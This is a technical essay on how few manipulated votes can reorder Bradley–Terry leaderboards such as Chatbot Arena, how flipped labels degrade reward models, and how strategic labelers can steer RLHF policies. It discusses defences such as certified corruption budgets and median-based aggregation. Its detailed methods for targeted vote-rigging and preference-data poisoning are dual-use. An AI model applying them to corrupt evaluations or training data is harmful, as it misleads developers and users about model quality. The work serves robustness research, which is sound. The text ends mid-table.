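If 100 votes split evenly between A and B, the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is 0. If one voter then turns a loss for A into a win, the record becomes 51 to 49 and the gap becomes $\log(51/49)$, or 0.04. If A already leads by 98 to 2, the same change makes it 99 to 1, and the gap rises from 3.89 to 4.60, a shift of 0.70. On the usual Elo scale, the two shifts are 7 points and 122 points.

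Flipping a vote is the same as deleting it and adding its opposite, so in each row below, the score changes from the deletion and the addition sum to the change from the flip.

| A's record against B | Flip one loss | Delete one loss | Add one win | A's wins that must flip before B leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 75–25 | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.013 | 26 |
| 90–10 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.011 | 41 |
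| 98–2 | 0.703 | 0.693 | 0.010 | 49 |

If one of two items wins a share $p$ of $N$ votes, flipping one vote shifts the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores by about $1/(Np(1-p))$. With 100 votes, the shift is about 0.04 at an even split and 0.51 at 98–2, because the log-odds curve gets steeper as the number of losses approaches zero. At 99–1, flipping the last loss makes the estimated gap infinite.

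One vote therefore moves the score most when it is least likely to change the order. At 98–2, a single flip can move the score by 0.70, but it takes 49 flips to put B ahead. At 50–50, one flip decides the winner while moving the score by only 0.04. Leaderboard readers mostly care about the order, but in RLHF the size of the gap also matters because the language model trains on the scores.

The number of votes needed to reverse two models' order depends on the margin between them. If A wins a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of $N$ votes against B, its wins exceed its losses by $2\delta N$. A forged vote for B cuts that lead by one and a flipped vote cuts it by two, so the two tie after about $2\delta N$ forgeries or $\delta N$ flips. In the Arena ranking with 31 points between first and tenth place, neighbouring models are 3.4 points apart on average. A gap that size corresponds to about 505 wins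 in 1,000 direct votes. If only those direct votes counted, five flips would produce a tie.

### Votes on other models

A leaderboard fit uses every vote, and most votes do not involve the two models a reader is comparing. For comparison $n$, let $x_n$ be a list with one entry per model: $+1$ for the first model, $-1$ for the second and 0 for the rest. As before, $p_n$ is the predicted chance that the first model wins, and $y_n$ is 1 if it did win. The gradient of that vote's log-likelihood is $(y_n-p_n)\,x_n$, which is large when the result was an upset and close to zero when the fit expected it. The Hessian,

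$$H=\sum_{n} p_n(1-p_n)\,x_n x_n^{\top},$$

measures how quickly the likelihood falls as the scores move away from their fitted values. (The model with its score fixed at zero has no row or column in it.) Multiplying the vote's gradient by the inverse Hessian gives the vote's approximate influence on every score, a standard tool in statistics that Oyarhoseini and colleagues apply to leaderboards. For a deletion and a flip, the changes are

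$$\Delta\theta_{\text{delete}}\approx-(y_n-p_n)\,H^{-1}x_n, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{flip}}\approx(1-2y_n)\,H^{-1}x_n.$$

With two answers, $H$ is the single number $Np(1-p)$, and the flip formula reduces to the one above. The flip formula has no $p_n$ outside the Hessian, so reversing an expected result moves the scores as far as reversing an upset between the same two models. The effect of deleting a vote, however, depends on how likely the result was. Removing a win with a fitted probability of 98% changes almost nothing, while removing one with a fitted probability of 2% does nearly as much as flipping it.

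The list $x_n$ has only two non-zero entries, but $H^{-1}x_n$ usually has many more. If B's score falls, the predicted wins of every model that has played B rise. Their actual wins have not changed, so the fit adjusts their scores too, until predicted and actual wins match again.

With three evenly matched models and 100 votes on each pair, a voter who prefers B to C but votes for C lowers B's score by 0.013 relative to A and raises C's by 0.013. A gains on B even though it wasn't in the vote. Flipping an A–B vote in A's favour increases A's score relative to B by 0.027, twice as much. To a first approximation, this two-to-one ratio holds for any number of models and however weak C is, provided A and B are level and have met the same opponents equally often. The Borda count gives the same ratio, because a direct flip adds a point to A and takes one from B, while a false vote for C takes a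 point from B and leaves A's total unchanged.

### How few votes change the leader

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used the influence formula to estimate how much each possible flip, deletion or added vote would shift the gap between the leader and its challengers. They made the most effective changes and refitted the scores to check the result, giving up if changing 5% of the data did not change the leader. On the Arena data, changing the leader took three flips, five deletions or nine added votes. The table gives the number of changes that put a different competitor first in each dataset.

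| Dataset | Votes or games | Flips | Deletions | Additions with a chosen winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | no change within 5% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | no change within 5% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | no change within 5% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 55 |
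| ATP tennis | 278 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Every row needs fewer flips than any other kind of change. Vision Arena, MT-Bench and tennis need exactly half as many flips as deletions, which matches the formula for results between evenly matched competitors, where $y_n-p_n$ is about one half. WebDev Arena needs 12 flips but 179 deletions, which would fit a leader whose wins were mostly expected, since deleting those wins changes the score little.

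Changing the top of the ranking takes flips in 1.4% of the votes on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 0.005% on Arena. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) suggest that MT-Bench is probably sturdier because of its expert annotators and careful prompts. Its 58 annotators were mostly graduate students, who judged answers to 80 prepared questions. But MT-Bench also compares only six models, while the Arena data has 64, and a shorter list has fewer chances of a near-tie at the top. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

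Reversing 15 of 109,892 basketball results changes which team ranks first, even though game results don't depend on anyone's opinion. Two competitors that are almost level are enough to make a ranking this fragile.

Huang and colleagues considered only deletions and found an even smaller set in the same Arena data: deleting two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The fitted model gave those losses a low probability, so deleting each one moved the scores almost as much as flipping it would have. Both searches choose votes by approximation and then refit the model exactly, so their counts are reliable upper limits on the minimum number of votes needed.

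Random changes to the votes have much less effect than chosen ones. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets, the leader kept first place in every trial. Oyarhoseini and colleagues saw the same contrast in the whole ranking, where 30 chosen flips visibly disturbed the order and 30 random ones hardly changed it.

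Removing a whole model has a larger effect than either. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model in the Arena data and the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 of the remaining models changed rank. One moved ten places, and five members of the top ten changed. Leaderboard operators do this whenever they retire a model, without any false votes.

### What confidence intervals protect against

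A change of leader may not mean much if the top two scores differ by only a fraction of a point, too little to trust. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must overtake the other by enough that their 95% confidence intervals no longer overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Arena data, one flip reversed 22nd and 23rd place, and 12 separated their intervals. On MT-Bench, reversing second and third place took 7 flips, and separating their intervals took 33.

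Huang and colleagues tested a ranking rule that Arena itself has used, which places one model below another only if their intervals do not overlap. Changing the set of models in first place then took 29 deletions instead of 2, which is still only 0.05% of the votes.

Confidence intervals measure random error, which shrinks relative to the total as votes accumulate. Among 10,000 votes between two equal models, each model's number of wins has a standard deviation of 50. A lead of two standard deviations is 5,100 wins to 4,900, and flipping 100 votes, or 1%, erases it. Among a million votes, an equally significant lead is 501,000 to 499,000, and flipping 1,000 votes, or 0.1%, erases it. A leaderboard with more votes can detect smaller differences, but a rater can reverse those differences by flipping a smaller share of the votes.

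Leaderboards have many such small differences. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament between AI coding agents, ranks 11 entrants with a Bradley–Terry fit and cannot separate any two neighbours at 95% confidence. Its leader could plausibly rank anywhere from first to fifth. According to the paper, such overlaps are common in head-to-head arenas.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, propose publishing the number of false votes that each claim that one model leads another can withstand. At a confidence level the platform chooses, such as 95%, either the claim is correct or more than that many votes were false. This guarantee holds at all times, even if an attacker watches every published number and casts false votes in one burst.

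The method works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the claim before every vote. If the claim is false and the votes are genuine, the gambler will rarely get rich. A cap on each bet limits how much one false vote can multiply the gambler's money. The number of false votes the claim can withstand is the evidence beyond the usual threshold divided by the most evidence that one false vote could add. This number is about half as large for flips as for forgeries. For independent votes without ties, it grows by almost $2\delta$ forgeries or $\delta$ flips per vote, which is close to the number needed to make the pair even.

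On 1.8 million Arena votes, the method certified that the order of clearly separated models would hold even with about 2,000 forged votes. When it covered every pair at once, it could not certify at all that GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In replays of the same data, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to make ordinary confidence intervals support a false order.

### Lifting one chosen model

Reordering the closest pair of models is easier than raising a particular model. Fleisig and colleagues tested how far added votes could raise each model in a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each target model, they added up to 10,000 votes on random pairs, always choosing the winner that helped the target most. Some models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Fewer than 2,000 added votes, under 2% of the total, could raise many models by two or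 three places.

A quicker voting rule, which skipped the recalculation after each vote, raised a model by at most 15 places. But it brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the full calculation. Models that began in second to fourth place were the hardest to move, partly because they had already appeared in more comparisons.

In a regression on the results, the best predictor of a model's rise was the number of rivals within 50 Elo points above it. When many rivals are that close, a small increase in score moves a model past many of them, so the number of places gained can exaggerate how much the scores changed.

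Oyarhoseini and colleagues used the influence formula on a similar task, trying to push a model just across a chosen rank as pairs arrived one at a time. This took about 74 changed votes on average, compared with 92 for an earlier vote-rigging method.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attack needs rises roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the attack that gained two or three places with 2,000 votes would need about 100,000 there. This is consistent with the calculation above, where the share of votes needed shrank because the lead shrank as votes accumulated. Here the gaps between models stay the same. Fleisig and colleagues did not test these attacks on a live leaderboard, and their main results assume that voters know which models they are judging.

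Some of the largest rises in rank needed no false votes. A model's supporters can choose prompts on which it does well, such as prompts in one language, and vote honestly. This raised models by up to 15 places, and in some cases 500 prompts made a difference. Adding ten copies of a conveniently chosen rival also raised models by up to 15 places, though usually by one to seven. Doing both raised one model by 45 places. A rating format would not prevent supporters from choosing favourable prompts, because they could honestly give the model's answers high ratings.

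Fleisig and colleagues also tried to defend against the copies by changing the Bradley–Terry fit so that wins by models with poor records count for less. They borrowed the idea from a variant of the Borda count that gives $1/r$ points for rank $r$. With this change, the largest rise from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

### Near-ties between ratings

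The small numbers from Arena don't show whether pairwise comparisons are easier to manipulate than ratings, because none of these studies measures a leaderboard that averages ratings of the same models.

Suppose 100 people rate A and 100 rate B on a 1 to 7 scale. A's ratings add up to 500 and B's to 505, so B's average is 0.05 higher. If one person changes their rating of A from 1 to 7, A's total becomes 506 and its average is 0.01 higher than B's. In 100 pairwise comparisons split 51 to 49, one flipped vote produces a tie, and reversing the order takes two.

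The two leads are about equally small relative to the noise if ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1.5. The gap between two means of 100 ratings then has a standard error of about 0.21, so a lead of 0.05 is about a quarter of a standard error. The number of wins in 100 votes between equal answers has a standard error of 5, so 51 wins is a fifth of a standard error above an even split.

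Moving one rating across the whole scale shifts the gap by 0.06, or 0.28 standard errors. Flipping one vote shifts the count by one, or 0.2 standard errors. The rating has about 1.4 times the effect, but only if the rater's honest score is at the opposite end of the scale from the one they report. Someone who honestly rates A 4 but reports 7 shifts the gap by 0.14 standard errors, less than a flipped vote does. Measured in standard errors, a mean is not much easier to move than a Bradley–Terry fit.

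The formats differ more in who can make the change. In a direct vote between A and B, people who prefer A can't exaggerate as they can when ratings are averaged, so the extra votes must come from people who prefer B but want A to win, such as employees of A's developer. On a leaderboard that compares many models, people who prefer A can regain some of this power by voting for B's other opponents, though each such vote has half the effect. The flip counts in these studies do not distinguish voters who would have to lie about A from voters who would only have to lie about a filler.

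### Why a reward model responds differently

The Arena data has 57,477 votes on 64 models, each with one score, so each model appears in about 1,800 comparisons on average. A reward model has millions of adjustable weights, and most of the answers it learns from appear in only one or a few comparisons. It doesn't rank a fixed list of competitors, so three votes can't change which one is first. A false vote changes the weights, which changes the scores of other answers with similar features.

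The influence formula also applies to reward models, with the network's weights in place of the scores. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and trained on 15,000 comparisons. Even with a training method that adjusts only a small part of the network, each vote's gradient has 42 million entries and the Hessian is too large to invert, so they approximated the inverse and compressed the gradients. The formula also assumes a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't have, so the results are rougher than for a leaderboard.

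They used influence scores to find bad labels, not to measure how far the reward model moved. After they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour long answers, or 4.17% to favour flattering ones, the scores identified the flipped labels better than the other methods they tested. The method needed a small set of trusted comparisons. Human annotators checked 100 labels that it flagged in the original dataset and judged 47 of them wrong.

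Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of false labels by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 0% to 50% of the training pairs. The experiment used two networks, DeBERTa with 86 million weights and Gemma-2-2B with about two billion. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of the pairs were swapped for the smaller network and 33% for the larger one.

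A designer who tracks only accuracy could miss this damage. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on clean labels. The picks got worse as more labels were swapped, and at 50% they were no better than random. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with 50% of labels swapped, scored its own picks higher as the number of candidates grew.

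*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for random errors. Its reward model averaged 0.843 on RewardBench with clean labels and 0.757 when half of the labels were random. This isn't directly comparable with Wu's apparently worse result at 50%, because swapping half the labels in a two-way choice leaves no information about which answer is better, while randomizing half leaves the other half intact.

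These results describe careless raters better than strategic ones, who would not spread their false votes evenly. Wu's targeted test, which comes closer to strategic voting, swapped the preferences in 30% of the pairs, choosing either the clearest preferences or the closest. Swapping the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it. In the smaller network, 40% of the preferences on new pairs reversed after the close swaps and 23% after the clear ones.

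Flipping close calls does more harm even though a flip moves the score gap between two answers furthest when the preference is clear. Wu's explanation is that the reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. If so, a strategic rater does the most harm on pairs where a false vote looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. The finding comes from one dataset and two fairly small networks, and most individual raters could supply far less than the 30% of votes that were flipped.

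Comparing these percentages with the three flips on Arena would be misleading. Three is the smallest number of deliberately chosen flips that changes one position, while most of the reward-model percentages are rates of random error, measured by their average effect. A fairer comparison is with random deletion of votes, which usually left Arena's leader in first place. None of these reward-model experiments measures how few well-chosen votes would tilt a chatbot's answers on a single topic.

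*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for simple reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, ordinary pooled training approaches a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof, if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and each labeler's share of the votes is the same on every question. In that limit, labelers can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. When choices are partly random, labelers still have an incentive to vote more consistently than their true preferences would lead them to.

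## Whether the rater wants an accurate score or a preferred outcome

Taking the median of an answer's ratings rewards honesty only if the rater wants the combined score to be close to the score they think the answer deserves. A wine judge might want that, but an employee who wants their company's model to finish first does not, and neither does a labeler who wants a chatbot to repeat a favourite narrative.

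Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, list several things a judge may want. Some want to give the grade they believe is right, and some want to pull the final grade towards it. Others want to change the result for outside reasons, as a judge did in the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics. Designers can't observe these motives, which change from one competition to the next. Their strategy-proof-in-grading property concerns only a judge's influence on the final grade and guarantees nothing about which competitor wins. Under this property, a judge who graded above the final result can only lower it by changing their report.

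### Two answers with medians of 4 and 3

In *Comparison of Three Voting Systems*, Brams considers two candidates with medians of 4 and 3 on a six-point scale, where the higher median wins. A voter who honestly gives one of them a 5 or 6 and the other a 1 or 2 can't change the outcome by lying, because the preferred candidate's grade is already above that candidate's median and the other's is already below. But a voter who grades both candidates high, or both low, has a reason to give the preferred one the top grade and the other the bottom grade.

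Another of his examples has the same medians, with five voters:

| Voter | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

B wins with a median score of 4 to A's 3, although four of the five voters prefer A. Voter 1, who rates both candidates generously, can make A win by falsely lowering B's score from 5 to 1, which drops B's median to 1. Voter 4, who rates both harshly, can make A win by falsely raising A's score from 2 to 6, which lifts A's median to 6.

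Each lie gives the majority what it wanted, so the manipulation arguably improves the result here. Brams finds it disturbing that a candidate whom only one voter prefers can win on median score. But a developer who chose the median to collect honest scores would be collecting false ones.

Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, identify the pairs on which raters cannot change the winner by exaggerating when the higher median wins. They call a pair of candidates (here, answers) "polarized" if raters who grade one higher always grade the other lower. Suppose an odd number of raters are lined up from the one who rates A highest to the one who rates A lowest. Their ratings of B run the opposite way, so the middle rater gives the median rating of both answers, and the answer that this rater prefers wins. If that is B, everyone who prefers A already rates A at or above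 its median and B at or below its median, so raising their ratings of A or lowering their ratings of B would not change either median.

Balinski and Laraki add that this condition is necessary to prevent manipulation. With only two answers, a designer could avoid it by counting how many raters scored A above B, but this majority vote discards the rating scale. With three or more answers, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any strategyproof rule for picking a winner from ratings is either a dictatorship or can elect only two of the answers.

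The ten-rater example was polarized, since the raters who gave A 6 gave B 5 and the others did the reverse, which is why the four A supporters could do nothing against the medians. Pairs of AI answers are probably less polarized, because some raters are generous to everything and most people give high marks to both answers in a well-written pair. Elections aren't fully polarized either. In an experiment alongside the 2007 French presidential election, 14.3% of 1,733 voters gave the same grade to Nicolas Sarkozy, on the right, and Ségolène Royal, on the left. Balinski and Laraki reply that voters are most tempted to manipulate when a pair is polarized, so medians protect against manipulation when that protection is most needed. That is plausible for citizens who dislike one side, but less so for a developer's employee, whose stake doesn't depend on how good they think either answer is.

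With a third candidate, honest middle grades can backfire. Brams supposes that 49 voters grade Gore 6, Nader 3 and Bush 1, that 3 grade Nader 6, Gore 2 and Bush 1, and that 48 grade Bush 6, Gore 2 and Nader 1. The medians are 3 for Nader, 2 for Gore and 1 for Bush, so Nader wins even though he is the favourite of only three voters. If two of the Gore voters lower Nader from 3 to 1, his lower median drops to 1 and Gore wins.

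A rater can sometimes get a better outcome by not voting. In another of Brams's examples, five voters give A a median of 4 and B a median of 3. Two more voters then honestly give A 6 and B 5. A's median stays at 4 but B's rises to 5, so the votes of two people who preferred A make B win. This can't happen with a mean, because each new voter adds more to A's total than to B's.

### Two labelers and one policy

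RLHF also ends in a choice between answers, because labelers receive the trained chatbot's policy (its way of answering), not the reward scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure each labeler's gain by that policy, whereas in earlier work by Hao and Duan, labelers try to influence only the estimated reward.

Their smallest example has two labelers and two possible answers. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first labeler values only detail, with weights (1, 0), and the second only warmth, with weights (0, 1). Answer $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer $b$ has (3/4, 0). The developer picks the answer with the highest total reward.

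| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true value | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeler's true value | 1/2 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | 3/4 |
| First labeler's value after claiming (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the false claim | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When both labelers are honest, the chatbot gives $a$ and the first labeler's payoff is 1/2. If the first labeler claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the chatbot gives $b$. The first labeler's payoff then rises to 3/4, and the other's drops from 1/2 to zero. Any claimed dislike above 1/2 would have been enough to make the chatbot give $b$.

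The labelers express their weights only by comparing answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first labeler would honestly choose $b$ over $a$ about 56% of the time, and the false weights raise that to 68%. When two answers differ only by one unit of warmth, an honest first labeler picks at random, while a dishonest one picks the colder answer 73% of the time. The dishonest labeler therefore overstates how consistently they prefer some answers and invents a few preferences.

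The first labeler prefers $b$ by 1/4 but claims to prefer it by 3/4, without reversing the order of $a$ and $b$. If the two labelers rated the answers instead and the developer added up the ratings, the first labeler could do the same thing by lowering their rating of $a$ from 1/2 to 0.

Changing the objective doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the worst-off labeler as happy as possible, fails on a similar case. Suppose the second labeler has weights (1/2, 1/2), so $a$ is worth 1/2 to each labeler, while $b$ is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. The method picks $a$. If the first labeler again reports (1, −1), $a$ appears to be worth nothing to them, so the method switches to $b$, which they prefer.

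### What one labeler can do, and what full protection costs

The liar gained only modestly in that example, but the loss to everyone else can be much larger, as in the earlier case of a labeler who overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct that case for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates the labelers' rewards and maximises their sum. In a numerical version of their construction, there are eleven labelers and three features, and no labeler's weight vector can be longer than 1. Ten labelers value only the first feature, each at 0.1, and the eleventh values only the second, at 1. Answer $a$ has 0.99 of the first feature, and answer $b$ has 0.1 of the second and 0.995 of the third, which no one values.

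With honest reports, $a$ has a total of 0.99 and $b$ has a total of 0.1, so the chatbot gives $a$ and the eleventh labeler gets nothing. If the eleventh labeler instead claims to value the third feature at 1, the reported total for $b$ rises to 0.995 and the chatbot switches to $b$. True welfare drops from 0.99 to 0.1, and that labeler gets all of the remaining 0.1. Replacing the 0.1 in $b$ with a smaller number can make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

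The damage depends on the honest labelers having weak preferences. Each cares a tenth as much as the liar may claim to, so they choose $a$ over $b$ about 52% of the time, while the liar chooses $b$ 73% of the time. If the ten honest labelers valued the first feature at 1 each, $a$ would have a total of 9.9 and no single false report could overturn it. More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited votes from each labeler. Estimating each labeler's reward separately wouldn't help either if the method then adds up the estimates.

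A designer could insist on strict strategyproofness instead. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ labelers then secures at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. The proof turns RLHF into an election. It takes a single prompt with many possible answers and gives each answer a feature of its own, so that labelers can have any preferences over them. A strategyproof method that always picks one answer for each set of reports is then a strategyproof voting rule, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem leaves only two kinds:

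- A dictatorship follows one labeler. Let that labeler value answer 1 at 1 and answer 2 at almost 1, while the other labelers value answer 2 at 1 and answer 1 at almost nothing. The rule picks answer 1, worth about 1 in total, when answer 2 is worth almost $k$.
- A rule limited to two fixed answers can miss everything of value, since both may be worthless to everybody.

With ten labelers, the guarantee is therefore no better than a tenth of the best welfare.

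The argument is weaker for policies that use chance. The paper treats every strategyproof random rule as a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two answers, but Gibbard's theorem also allows other rules that use a single ballot. One such rule picks a labeler at random and tosses a coin between that labeler's top two answers. In the paper's test case, every labeler has a different favourite and the same second choice, so this rule picks the shared answer half the time and achieves about half of the best welfare. That share falls to $1/k$ if the shared answer is instead everyone's close third choice, so the limit may well hold, but the paper's proof doesn't establish it.

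Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. But when they fitted preferences to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, that pattern didn't arise in any of the four datasets, and the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare.

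### A median over labelers' weights

Since strict protection can be so expensive, Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for the median of separately fitted weights, under which lying can gain only a little. Their full method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the result of a Bradley–Terry fit), works in four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each labeler's comparisons alone, which gives one weight per feature for that labeler.
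2. Around each labeler's weights, draw a region that contains the weights they voted by with high probability.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median of each feature's weights across labelers. Repeat for every possible pick, which gives a range of medians.
4. Score each possible policy by its lowest average reward over that range, and choose the policy with the highest such score.

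The last step, pessimism, stops the policy from relying on a feature that looks good only because there is little data about it.

With $n$ comparisons per labeler and $d$ features, labeler $i$'s gain from misreporting is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$c\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\kappa_i$ is large when labeler $i$'s comparisons give little information about some policy that the chatbot might adopt. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Ordinary guarantees for learning from recorded data require information only about the best policy, but this one requires information about every policy, because a lying labeler could steer the chatbot towards any of them. The labeler can't change $\kappa_i$, because it depends only on which answers the developer chose to show.

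One of the guarantee's two main assumptions is that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of features the developer already knows. Real reward models learn their own features, and the paper leaves rewards that aren't weighted sums to future work.

The other is the condition, mentioned earlier, that a gain on one feature never forces a loss on another. The average feature values that the chatbot can reach then form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. The best policy pushes each feature to the top of its range if its median weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. Only the sign of each median matters, so a majority vote decides each feature. A labeler who likes warmth already counts as one vote for it and gains nothing by exaggerating.

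Without the box, Brams's problem returns. Suppose the chatbot can only choose between the earlier answers $a$ and $b$, and three labelers weigh detail and warmth at (5, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3). The medians are 3 and 2, so $a$ scores 2.5 and $b$ scores 2.25. The first labeler prefers $b$, which is worth 3.75 to them, to $a$, which is worth 3.5. Like the generous voter in Brams's table, this labeler likes both things and can gain by understating one. If they report a weight of 1 for warmth, the median for warmth falls to 1 and $b$ wins by 2.25 to 2.

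The setting of the $1/k$ proof doesn't satisfy the box assumption either, because a chatbot that gives one answer more often must give the others less often. This difference is why the method can escape the $1/k$ limit, but it is also a reason for doubt, since real answers have limited room and features often trade off.

### How good the resulting policy is

The paper bounds the method's welfare loss by the sum of two terms, which depend on the number of labelers $k$ and the number of comparisons each one makes, $n$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the first term is $\sqrt{d/k}$ and reflects the gap between a median and a mean. The second comes from estimation error and is $k\sqrt{d/n}$ multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the best policy. Because of the factor $k$, doubling the number of labelers means that each needs four times as many comparisons to keep the second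 term the same. The method therefore suits a small, stable group of annotators and would be hard to use on a leaderboard whose visitors each vote a few times.

The $\sqrt{d/k}$ term depends on a lemma that the median of many labelers' weights approaches their mean. This is true if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 40% give it +1, the mean is +0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many labelers there are. The chatbot would avoid the feature even though including it would raise average welfare. So the claim that the method converges to the best policy needs an extra assumption about how opinions are distributed.

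Raters can still exaggerate here, but it does little harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategy that is best whatever the other raters do may inflate a weight but never reverses its sign. An inflated weight moves a rater's region further from zero, which makes the method less likely to mistake the sign. The paper argues that this kind of exaggeration never worsens the policy and occasionally improves it.

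### What would change if the labelers gave ratings

All of this work uses pairwise comparisons. A single lying labeler can manipulate Pessimistic Social Welfare, while the median method is nearly safe, even though both can use the same votes. The median method gets its protection from keeping each labeler's votes separate and taking medians of the fitted weights. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which treats annotators as strategic once they understand how their votes count, lists incentives, sampling strategies and aggregation rules as the designer's choices, but not feedback format.

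Kleine Buening and colleagues don't analyse ratings, and they leave other models of how people choose to future work. The $1/k$ limit would almost certainly hold for ratings too, though this is an inference from their proofs. The proof of the limit uses only the labelers' values and the answer the method finally picks, so it doesn't depend on the labelers having communicated those values through comparisons.

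The median method should also carry over to ratings. The proof of its guarantee starts with the case where the developer knows each labeler's reported weights exactly, and in that case no labeler can gain by being dishonest. A gain becomes possible only when the developer has to estimate the weights. With ratings, the developer can estimate them by fitting each labeler's scores to the features, adjusting for how generous that labeler is. The error should again shrink as labelers judge more answers.

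Ratings might need fewer judgments than comparisons. The constant in the bound for comparisons contains the factor $2+e^{x}+e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the largest possible reward. The factor grows from about 5 when $x$ is 1 to about 57 when $x$ is 4, because a labeler with strong preferences votes the same way nearly every time, which reveals little about how strong those preferences are. A rating shows strength directly, but a scale that stops at 7 compresses strong opinions, which breaks the assumption of a weighted sum. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

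That protection does not apply when the chatbot is trained to give the answer with the highest median rating. This procedure works like Brams's election, with the chatbot's answer as the winner.

Comparisons do have the advantage of leaving out how strongly a labeler prefers an answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that settle each question the chatbot will face by a separate vote between two answers. Any such rule is strategyproof if it uses only which answer each person supports, follows a unanimous vote, and never moves against an answer that gains a supporter. Comparisons from a labeler who always picks the answer they prefer already show only which answer that person supports, whereas with ratings the designer has to discard the strength of each opinion.

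Their earlier result on pooled training with perfectly consistent labelers relies on the same reasoning, and it also requires the training questions to match those the chatbot will face. But their chatbot chooses between answers at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities, rather than always giving the higher-scoring one, so every false vote makes it give the worse answer slightly more often. If the four raters out of ten who support A vote for the filler over B, the chatbot will give them the filler more often when it chooses between those two.

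A developer who trains the chatbot to give only its top-scoring answer removes that drawback. The top answer in the pooled fit is then the one with the highest Borda count, so three false votes for the filler again put A first, and the filler never appears.

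## How often a rater could gain, and what the rater must know

Researchers can use simulations to measure how often a rater could gain by misreporting. They generate many sets of honest opinions, combine each set under several rules, and check in each case whether a misreport would have helped the rater.

### One strategic voter in a random electorate

Jennings ran such a simulation for rules that use rankings and rules that use ratings. For rankings, the computer gave every voter a random order of the options and found the winner under honest voting. It then picked one voter and tried every other ranking for that voter. A trial counted as manipulable if any of these rankings elected an option the voter honestly preferred to the original winner. There were 10 to 1,000 voters and three, four or six options, with at least 60,000 trials for nearly every combination.

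For ratings, the computer gave each voter random scores, using whole numbers from 0 to 10 for range voting, whole numbers from 0 to 100 for the linear median, and six grades for majority judgment. Here it had to test only one false scorecard, because if any scorecard can elect an option the voter prefers to the one that wins under honest voting, this one can. It gives the maximum to every such option and the minimum to all the rest.

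The ranking rule Kemeny–Young picks the overall order that agrees with the most pairwise preferences on the ballots. Majority Borda, also a ranking rule, gives each option Borda points but orders the options by their median points instead of the sum. The table shows how often the chosen voter could gain.

| Rule | 3 options, 10 voters | 3 options, 1,000 voters | 6 options, 10 voters | 6 options, 1,000 voters |
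|---|---|---|---|---|
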